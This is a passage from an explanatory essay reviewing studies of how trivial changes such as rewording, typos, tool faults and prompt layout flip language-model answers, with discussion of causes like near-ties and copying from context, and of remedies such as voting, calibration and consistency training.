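*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tests newer models and compares ordinary accuracy with reliable@10, a stricter score that uses variants of each test case. When the instruction set a number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96.0 per cent on the ordinary score to 88.0 on the stricter one, and Qwen3 32B fell from 83.1 to 40.0. Simple formatting requirements, such as adding a postscript, caused much smaller drops. The variants test small nuances between instructions, so trivial changes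 may not explain the whole drop. Users can still foresee some failures, since they can learn to check word counts and worry less about postscripts.

### Judging a model by its successes

Users also form expectations from experience. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who had seen a model get something right or wrong judged where else it would succeed. These judgements were consistent enough for a program to predict, but the models' successes followed a different pattern. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

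A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and users can choose which of 100 questions to give a model.

| | Would get right, of 100 | Questions users give it | Right | Wrong | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 | +10 |
| Stronger model | 80 | 70 | 60 | 10 | −30 |

People trust the weaker model only with questions it can handle because it fails so often, but the stronger one impresses them enough that they give it questions it gets wrong. They likely misplace their trust because they judge models as they judge one another. Someone who can solve a calculus problem can almost certainly add, but that inference is less safe for a language model.

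Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from one question to another, but not from one wording to another. Expecting a model to still answer a question correctly after it is reworded is about the smallest generalisation anyone can make, so people probably make it with great confidence. Experience with one model also gives people little help in predicting another's failures, because the questions on which answers flip differ from model to model.

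### Rephrased instructions, faulty tools and changed interfaces

Foresight matters more for agents, which may act before anyone checks their work. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customers who contact an airline to change bookings or get refunds. The team used 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

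They ran every task five times to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

Outcome consistency equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. It is 1 minus twice the chance that two runs have different outcomes, so it measures rerun noise. It was low for all the models, although the team set the temperature to zero wherever they could. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and on GAIA the cost of a task also varied a lot between runs.

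When a model fails at a task consistently, a user who asks twice can still be misled, but a tester can find the failure more easily because it will also occur in the test.

To measure robustness, the team changed the conditions in three ways and compared accuracy before and after.

| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased instruction | casual typing, with "pls", missing words and typos | large differences between models, with pronounced drops for several on GAIA |
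| Tool fault | a request times out or the server returns an error | accuracy close to normal for most models |
| Changed interface | "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM | accuracy close to normal for most models |

Most of the leading models handled rephrasing well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline agent has few valid actions, which limits the damage from a slight misreading. On GAIA, the same misreading can start the agent on a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. The newest models handled rephrased instructions modestly better than earlier ones.

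The rephrasings were less controlled than the edits in the best experiments on single questions. GPT-4o wrote them, and the only filtering the team describes removed stray formatting and versions shorter than ten characters. One of their examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rephrased version says that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the first two steps. Other rephrasings may have lost an important detail, which could lead to an answer being marked wrong because GAIA requires a nearly exact match.

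The interface test also changed capitalization and date formats in the GAIA questions and added "Please" and "Thank you", but accuracy hardly fell. Light edits to an instruction may therefore be much safer than rewriting it.

#### Why the tool faults did so little harm

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical faults well but stumble over a rephrased instruction. Part of the explanation may be that their agents rarely met a fault. In the procedure they publish, each call to a tool has a 20 per cent chance of a fault, but the test software then retries the call up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. The share of calls for which the agent receives an error is therefore

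0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021,

or about 2 per cent. An agent that makes ten calls would have about a 19 per cent chance of seeing even one.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, used a much higher fault rate, with up to 40 per cent of calls going wrong and a limit of five random faults per task. They tested seven models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax families, on ten sets of tasks. Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points, although the smallest drops could be due to chance. On one set of shopping tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 lost 9.7 points and a small Qwen model lost 46.7.

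The two experiments used different models, so the level of tool faults may not explain the whole difference in results. But agents clearly aren't robust to tool faults in general, and the contrast with rephrasing depends on how severe each test is.

A tool fault also isn't a trivial change. An agent that can't reach the flight database lacks information it needs, so some loss of performance is expected, whereas rephrasing an instruction removes no information.

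Most of the faults are also easier to notice than rewording. Six of the nine kinds that Chen and colleagues used produce an obvious sign, such as an error message, and the agent can respond by trying again or switching to another tool. In the other three, the tool returns incomplete, outdated or false data in its usual form. A rephrased instruction likewise gives the agent no sign that it should take extra care.

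Knowing about the faults in advance helped the small Qwen model. Chen and colleagues gave it notes on which tools usually recover, which can replace one another and when to give up. Its success rate with faults rose from 20.1 to 36.9 per cent, against 64.3 per cent without faults, so the notes recovered more than a third of the loss. The team updated the notes with the result of each finished task, but an agent in ordinary use might never learn those results. Similar notes about wording would be much harder to write, because an instruction has far more possible wordings than an agent has tools.

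#### What the accuracy ratio misses

Rabanser and colleagues measure all three kinds of robustness by the accuracy ratio, capped at 1. Tasks that flip from success to failure can be offset in this ratio by tasks that flip the other way. Users also can't tell from a ratio of 0.95 which tasks are at risk. An agent that admits it can't book a flight counts the same as one that books the wrong flight, although only the second failure is hidden from the user.

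The cap also biases the score slightly downward. A perfectly robust agent's accuracy may rise a little in one test and fall a little in another by chance, but the capped ratio includes only the fall. With a standard deviation of 0.05 around a true ratio of 1, the capped ratio would average about 0.98. A score just below 1 is therefore not evidence of fragility, especially on a benchmark with only 26 tasks.

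### Confidence and repetition as warnings

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in about 80 per cent of the tasks where it reports 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. A forecaster who predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people tell which days are more likely to be wet.

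Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, most of all in Claude. But every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, where the newer Claude models improved only modestly. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination matters more for finding particular failures, and the results for it are weaker. It has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The team also checked whether accuracy rose when they kept only the tasks with the highest confidence. On GAIA, it rose modestly for most models. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance, so an airline could not have used them to decide which refunds a person should check. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability there.

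Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with the Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. This score depends on accuracy, although they present their measures as independent of it. An agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of tasks and always reports 70 per cent confidence scores 0.79. One that succeeds at 90 per cent and always reports 90 per cent confidence scores 0.91, though its confidence is no better at distinguishing successes from failures. Higher accuracy can therefore account for part of any rise in the predictability score.

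Predictability, consistency and robustness count equally towards the overall reliability score. That score improved only slightly over about two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

None of these measures shows whether agents are less confident on tasks where rephrasing changes the result. An agent might correctly report high confidence on one wording of an instruction but fail on another. Agents also give these ratings after the task, when they may already have taken an action such as sending a refund.

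Users could also check a model by asking it the same question several times. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run, so a single successful run would have put them among the best.

Repeating a question is less likely to reveal errors when they are rarer. If a model gets a question right 90 per cent of the time, three runs will include both a right and a wrong answer only 27 per cent of the time. If it always gets one wording right and another wrong, repeating either wording will never reveal the difference. In Tjuatja and colleagues' survey experiment, too, the spread of repeated answers usually did not predict the effect of rewording.

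Users can check more directly by asking the same question in several wordings. Someone who tried all twelve of Hua and colleagues' templates would have seen the answers disagree on about a quarter of the questions that people marked. This takes twelve times as many queries, doesn't show which answer is right and gives no warning when every wording produces the same error. Trying two or three wordings may still be worthwhile before an important decision.

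The fourth premise is too strong, because difficulty, the type of task and a model's reported confidence all give some idea of how likely an answer is to be wrong. But the results don't show that any of these signals can identify the particular questions whose answers a trivial change will flip. It is still reasonable to claim, more narrowly, that a user who asks a question once, in one wording, usually gets no warning that another wording would have produced a different answer.

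### A trial of medical advice

Users choose their own words and may not know which details matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

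The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full description, but people who consulted the models did much worse. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

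The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, significantly less often than the control group's. They chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about as often as the control group.

Much of this loss had causes other than trivial input changes. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A model that hasn't been given a symptom is answering a different question, so a worse answer is not a sign of brittleness, although a doctor would ask for the missing details and a better medical assistant would too. More was lost after the model replied, because participants often left its correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of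 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better at picking out the right ones.

One pair of conversations comes closer to a failure caused by wording. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues call this an extreme case. They don't report sending either message again, so random variation could explain the difference. The messages also weren't equivalent, and in medicine a small detail, such as how suddenly a headache began, can matter a lot. The case shows how serious inconsistent advice can be, but not how often rewording causes it.

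The participants had little to help them tell good advice from bad. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some information to test the model's suggestions against it later. A few noticed mistakes and steered the conversation away from them, so people without medical training can sometimes catch these errors.

The trial also tested whether developers could have foreseen the problems. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did using the models. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real participants, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. They also varied too little, choosing the right course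 of action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and none of its three models was a reasoning model. Newer models would probably do better when given the full descriptions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people who consult those models would also do better.

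## Why answers flip, and whether the problem is fading

The fifth premise is that the losses persist as models improve. That depends partly on what causes the flips, because better models would remove some causes but not others.

### Near-ties

A model choosing between two answers gives each a probability. One measure of how strongly it prefers an answer is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. Log-odds are zero at 50 per cent and grow without limit as p approaches 100 per cent. Suppose a rewording lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.4.

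| Probability of the right answer before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|
| 55 | 45 |
| 75 | 67 |
| 90 | 86 |
| 98.2 | 97.3 |

The same disturbance reverses a preference of 55 per cent, can't flip any preference above 60 per cent, and hardly affects one of 98.2 per cent. If most flips are near-ties like the 55 per cent case, the model's probabilities degrade gracefully, and the abruptness comes from having to pick one answer at the end.

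Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested this on French questions from seven benchmarks. They left out apostrophes or accents, or added keyboard typos, changing at most about a tenth of the words. They read the answer probabilities directly from six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, without sampling, so random variation between runs can't explain the flips. They then sorted the questions each model had originally got right into four groups by the top answer's lead over the runner-up. In all six models, the group with the smallest leads had the highest flip rate. The rates were much lower in the other groups, except in the smallest Gemma's group with the next-smallest leads.

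Near-ties can flip when the same input is run again, as well as after rewording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges other models' answers. Rerunning the judge with the same instructions changed the verdict on 43.4 per cent of the prompts where it had shown no preference, but on only about 5 per cent of those where its preference was strongest. Strength of preference was measured in a separate run, so the count of changed verdicts did not itself create this pattern.

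Small shifts to near-ties can't explain every flip. *The Illusion of Robustness* measured how much random letters lowered success rates on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions. If a success rate falls by d, the log-odds of success must have shifted by at least

2 ln((1 + d) / (1 − d)).

The required shift is smallest when the success rate starts as far above 50 per cent as it ends below it. GPT-5.5's loss of 10 points needs a shift of only 0.4, so small disturbances to near-ties would be enough to cause it. GPT-5.4's loss of 26.2 points needs at least 1.1, and Mistral Large 3's loss of 47.3 points needs at least 2.1. Either the letters disturbed Mistral much more, or small shifts at several points in a long answer added up.

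Tjuatja and colleagues' survey experiment also fits poorly with the near-tie explanation. If a model is nearly tied between options, its answers should be spread evenly over them, but in most of the models tested, that spread did not predict the effect of rewording. Near-ties probably explain most flips after light typing errors but only part of the larger losses from irrelevant text.

### Tokens and familiar text

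One possible cause of the shift is tokenisation, the step that divides text into tokens. It would explain why typos, which break up familiar tokens, hurt most models in *Brittlebench* more than paraphrases did.

The French results fit this explanation less well. Yu and colleagues tested missing accents and typos in equal shares of words, and the typos did more harm. Leaving out an accent can change a word's tokens too, but French speakers often write "ecole" for "école", so models have probably seen the unaccented form many times. A model's familiarity with the altered spelling may matter as much as how the text is split into tokens. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that split the same letters into different tokens.

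*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a more general reason why familiarity should matter. Language models learn by predicting internet text, so they may remain sensitive to how probable a piece of text is, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. The paper predicts that models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, worse when the right answer is improbable text, and worse when the input is improbable, though the input's probability should matter less than the answer's.

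Decoding a cipher is a good test because the rule gives exactly one right answer, however odd that answer looks. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words.

This effect is large, but most trivial changes alter only the question, so the weaker of the two effects applies. Rewording the options in a multiple-choice test is an exception. When Kostić and colleagues' software changed "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", it made the correct answer a less probable string of words.

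When rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one, the model may have been right at first only because the original wording helped it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) introduced ParaEval, a scoring method that considers several phrasings of each option. Under this method, some of a small model's right answers became wrong because the correct option had originally benefited from short, common words. In one question, "mutualism" had beaten "parasite-host" partly for this reason. Other answers went from wrong to right because awkward phrasing had counted against the correct option.

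Familiar wording doesn't seem to make particular failures easy to predict. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) made nine variations of each of 11,469 questions and trained a classifier to predict which versions a model would answer correctly. On trivia questions, the classifier was right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with a little over half for always predicting failure. Some variations changed what was being asked. One replaced "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with "At which geographical location", and the model answered with Sudan's confluence instead of Khartoum.

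### Copying from the context

Irrelevant text may do harm by making a model more likely to repeat wrong words that the text contains. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a token gets a higher logit if it has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is a random word. The paper calls this effect contextual entrainment. A logit is the score a network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the log-odds between them.

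Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how it changes with a model's size. They put a short text in front of factual questions and recorded how much the logit of a word in that text rose. For seven Cerebras-GPT models, with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights), the rise followed

E(N) = a·N^b,

where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that larger models copy less.

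| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Word measured | b |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | −0.33 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | Paris | −0.14 |
| The water is warm. | warm | +0.09 |
| Calculator. | Calculator | +0.22 |

Larger models were less affected by a false statement but more likely to copy a random word. The effect of the false statement fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the effect of the random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A second family of models, Pythia, showed the same pattern. If this held for every kind of model, making models bigger would reduce one kind of distraction and worsen another.

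In the largest model, the random word gained 2.18 in log-odds against the right answer, over five times the shift that flips a 55 per cent preference. But "Calculator" starts so far behind "Berlin" as the capital of Germany that even this gain is unlikely to change the answer. Copying explains an error best when the copied word is a believable wrong answer, such as the number in "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" It doesn't directly explain how "grfogdm" could lead a model to miscalculate 22 / 2 + 9. Nor does it explain the soap problem, which Codex got wrong without using the number in the added sentence.

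The models in this experiment are also old and have no chat training. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how 20 models from four families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, copy whole sentences. Copying generally fell as models got larger, from 3.91 to 3.35 across the Qwen3 sizes, but susceptibility to distraction rose. The two papers measure different things, and their only shared finding is that size alone doesn't remove the problem.

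### Following a flip through the layers

A network processes its input in layers, each working on the numbers produced by the one before. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried to find the layer where a flip begins. They took 677 school arithmetic problems and changed either the characters' names or how numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a right answer became wrong. The table shows the percentage of problems that flipped.

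| Model | Names changed | Number format changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

These rates are surprisingly high for such mild edits. The models always chose the most probable token, so their answers should vary little between reruns, but the scoring may have contributed to the flips. The prompt required each model to put its answer after a marker, and a model given "5 dollars" is more likely to write "18 dollars" there. If the scoring software expected a bare number, it would have counted a correct answer as a flip.

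Han and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into a prediction, as if the network stopped there. They compared the predictions for the original and edited problems and recorded the first layer where the top token differed. In Mistral, this layer was on average 9.1 for problems whose answers flipped and 11.6 for those whose answers didn't. The other two models showed a similar gap. But the predictions also diverged early for many problems whose answers stayed the same. Their best measure for telling flips from stable answers scored 0.679, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

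Han and colleagues then took 60 flipped problems per model and copied the model's internal values from the original run into the run on the edited problem, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer for 43 problems in Llama, three in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures are concentrated in a few layers, while the other models' failures are spread across the network. But copying the values for all the changed words at the start of the network should almost recreate the original run if the two prompts have the same number of tokens. "$5" and "5 dollars" may not, so Qwen's score of zero could partly reflect misaligned tokens.

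Another of their tests fits more easily with near-ties. They switched off the main processing block in one layer of Qwen at a time, and for 29 of the 60 problems, doing this in at least one layer restored the right answer. With 28 layers to try, a question with two nearly tied answers has many chances to switch back to the right one.

Han and colleagues also tried to repair the failures but seldom succeeded, even when they could locate them. Adding a correction to the numbers inside the network fixed 12.2 per cent of the failures in Llama, 7.2 per cent in Qwen and 5.2 per cent in Mistral. Retraining a few selected layers did no better.

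### Reasoning and voting

If a flip begins as a near-tie between answers, a model can avoid it by reasoning before it answers. Reasoning removed much of the damage from random letters in *The Illusion of Robustness*, but it barely reduced Claude's loss from typos and similar edits in *Brittlebench*. It can also make a model more accurate without making it noticeably steadier. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), turning on reasoning in Qwen3 1.7B raised its share of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 16.9 to 53.1 per cent. Paraphrasing lowered that share by 1.1 points with reasoning on and raised it by 1.4 points with reasoning off. These results are not exactly comparable, because those with reasoning cover only 226 questions and those without cover 385.

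Voting treats the same problem from outside the model. The user asks a question in several wordings and takes the most common answer. Suppose that each of five paraphrases gives the right answer with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong answers agree. The majority is right with probability

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

Voting raises a success rate of 60 per cent to 68, but lowers a rate of 40 per cent to 32. If half the questions are of each kind, the average stays at 50 per cent. Voting favours the model's most common answer to each question, so it makes the answers more consistent whether or not they are right.

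If a user asks five paraphrases of a question and takes the most common answer, the right answer can win with only two votes when the wrong answers differ from one another. Such variation among wrong answers probably helped Codex, whose accuracy on problems with a distracting sentence rose when Shi and colleagues took the most common of 20 answers. But if the paraphrases tend to fail together, taking five answers is little more reliable than taking one. For example, if the user reworded only the question, the same irrelevant email would appear in all five prompts.

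Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested voting with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 in *When Punctuation Matters*. They gave the models ten classification and multiple-choice tasks in different layouts and measured the spread, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst layout. The table gives averages over the ten tasks.

| | Accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Accuracy with voting (%) | Spread with voting (points) |
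|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 4.5 | 74.2 | 2.8 |

Voting cut the spread by more than a third and left accuracy almost unchanged, roughly as expected from the arithmetic. A user who relies on voting gets fewer contradictory answers, but some wrong answers become harder to spot because they no longer vary.

### Adjusting for the layout

Seleznyov and colleagues ran their main comparison on eight small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 52 tasks and ten layouts. The best method was batch calibration, which assumes that if a model favours "A" on question after question in one layout, the layout is probably the cause. It averages the model's log-probability for each option over a batch of questions and subtracts that average before choosing an answer. This significantly reduced the spread in six of the eight models and raised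 average accuracy in all of them.

Averaging the probabilities from several layouts, which is similar to voting, reduced the spread in four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad layout could distort the average. A majority vote is less affected because each layout counts as one vote, however extreme its probabilities are.

They also trained models on questions in varied layouts with LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy rose a lot, as expected after training on the tasks, but the spread fell significantly in only one model and rose in another. Adding a penalty for giving different answers to different layouts made both accuracy and spread worse than training on the layouts alone.

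The methods did less well when the conditions changed. Seleznyov and colleagues made one answer correct for 90 per cent of the questions in each task, so that a preference for that answer was justified. Batch calibration still subtracted the preference, and its performance fell the most of all the methods. Models trained on a separate dataset instead of the test tasks were less accurate than the untrained models. New combinations of familiar layout features made little difference, but the training hadn't made the models steadier to begin with, so they had little robustness to lose.

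Some of the instability they measured may again come from marking. Small models' results varied more between layouts when the models had to write an answer and the software required an exact match than when the software compared the probabilities of the options. The difference was largest for the Gemma 2 models, and Hua and colleagues traced the variation in one of them, Gemma 2 9B, almost entirely to rigid marking.

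### Training for consistency

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis by Frederic Sadrieh, examines why training on many wordings improves robustness so little. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. If a batch contains the same question in several wordings, the software averages their gradients.

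In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two of the five wordings had opposite signs on 57 per cent of the weights, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. This is less disagreement than it sounds, because if the signs were random, at least two of the five would conflict on 94 per cent of the weights.

Sadrieh's main method, Prompt-TIES, handles the conflict by first discarding the smallest fifth of the values in each wording's gradient. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total push and averages only the values in that direction. If three wordings push a weight by +4, +3 and −2, ordinary averaging moves it by 1.7, while Prompt-TIES drops the −2 and moves it by 3.5.

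Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks and wordings. He measured how much the score for each question varied between wordings, leaving out questions that the model failed in every wording. In the two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved this variation, to about 0.06. If every answer were simply right or wrong, that level would mean that two randomly chosen wordings give different results on roughly one question in eight. The smaller of the two models also became more accurate, while the other lost some accuracy.

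The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, which he used only for those two, so the experiment can't show whether the method would help a large model with full training. Even so, the best 8-billion-parameter models varied less than half as much as the best small ones.

Greater consistency did not always mean better answers. Sadrieh inspected the six questions from one benchmark whose answers varied most after ordinary training. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

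The thesis also tested two established kinds of consistency training. One penalises a model when different wordings lead to different probabilities for the answer. In the Llama models, this made answers agree more on new questions in wordings from the training set, but not on new tasks and wordings. The other trains a model to form similar internal representations of a question's different wordings. When Sadrieh applied it to the prompt itself, the representations moved closer together as intended, but the answers became no more consistent.

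### Whether the remedies reach new kinds of change

A fix that works only on the edits its designers chose moves the failures to other edits. The model would then pass the published tests but still surprise its users.

Spelling correction, for example, can help with misspellings but not with a distracting sentence. When Yu and colleagues ran their most heavily edited French questions through a spelling checker before giving them to the models, Qwen3 8B recovered about half of the accuracy it had lost. Training can have the same limit. The Go programs learned to stop one attack but lost to a variation on it.

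Some remedies have generalized better. Prompt-TIES made small models steadier on tasks and wordings absent from training, but both training and testing used carefully written human prompts, without typos or irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues found that training on arithmetic problems with strong distractions also helped on unfamiliar problems. Reasoning is perhaps the most general remedy, since it isn't designed around any particular edit. But it helps much less with typos and factual recall than with calculation, so it does little about some kinds of change.

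### Comparing successive models

To find out whether the problem is fading, researchers have to give older and newer models the same edits and score their answers the same way. Comparing an early Llama model's 76-point spread with GPT-4.1's average spread of 3.2 points can't settle the question, because the Llama figure is the largest found in a search over many tasks and layouts, while the GPT-4.1 figure is an average over ten tasks.

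Three experiments come close for OpenAI's models. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, with the oldest model first.

| Change | Measure | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| All words scrambled | average on mathematical word problems | GPT-3.5-turbo 22.9, GPT-4 2.7 |
| Questions paraphrased | average on TruthfulQA | GPT-3.5 1.3, GPT-4o 0.8, GPT-4.1 2.6 |
| Random letters added | worst tenth of MMLU-Pro | GPT-4.1 19.7, GPT-5.4 26.2, GPT-5.5 10.0 |

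Models have improved greatly on scrambled text, but the paraphrase results from *Same Question, Different Answers* show no trend. Each model answered about 400 questions, so if one answer in ten flipped, chance alone would often move each figure by a point or two. The figures are also net losses, which can hide flips because changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong. Random letters harmed GPT-5.4 more than the older GPT-4.1, then harmed GPT-5.5 much less, so a comparison that stopped at GPT-5.4 would have suggested that the problem was getting worse.

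Among the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the newest coped modestly better with rephrased instructions.

Comparisons by size are easier to find, but they address a different question. In both model families that Yu and colleagues tested, the larger models lost less accuracy to heavy editing. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.7 at 32 billion. However, the larger models' predicted probabilities did not consistently deteriorate less. Seleznyov and colleagues found average spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points for two small models, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4.1 on the same tasks. In the earlier Llama 2 chat family, though, variation between prompts rose slightly from the smallest model to the largest, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*.

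No study seems to have fairly compared model generations on inputs found by search. CatAttack tested its three sentences on later models, but sentences found with an old model may miss a new one's weak points. A fair test of progress would run a fresh search against each generation. Evidence on whether newer models are less sensitive to layout is nearly as limited, because most comparisons are between small open models and large commercial ones of about the same age.

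Average losses have fallen on some tests, most clearly for scrambled text, so the premise that losses persist is too simple. However, recent models still flip their answers on individual questions, at rates that vary widely from one model to another.

Answers could keep flipping for some time because of near-ties. As a model improves, questions that used to be near-ties become settled, so its answers flip less often on a benchmark of fixed difficulty. But people then bring the model harder questions, and some of those will be near-ties. A test that allowed for this would match the difficulty of the questions to each generation of models, so that every generation had the same accuracy. None of the comparisons above does this.
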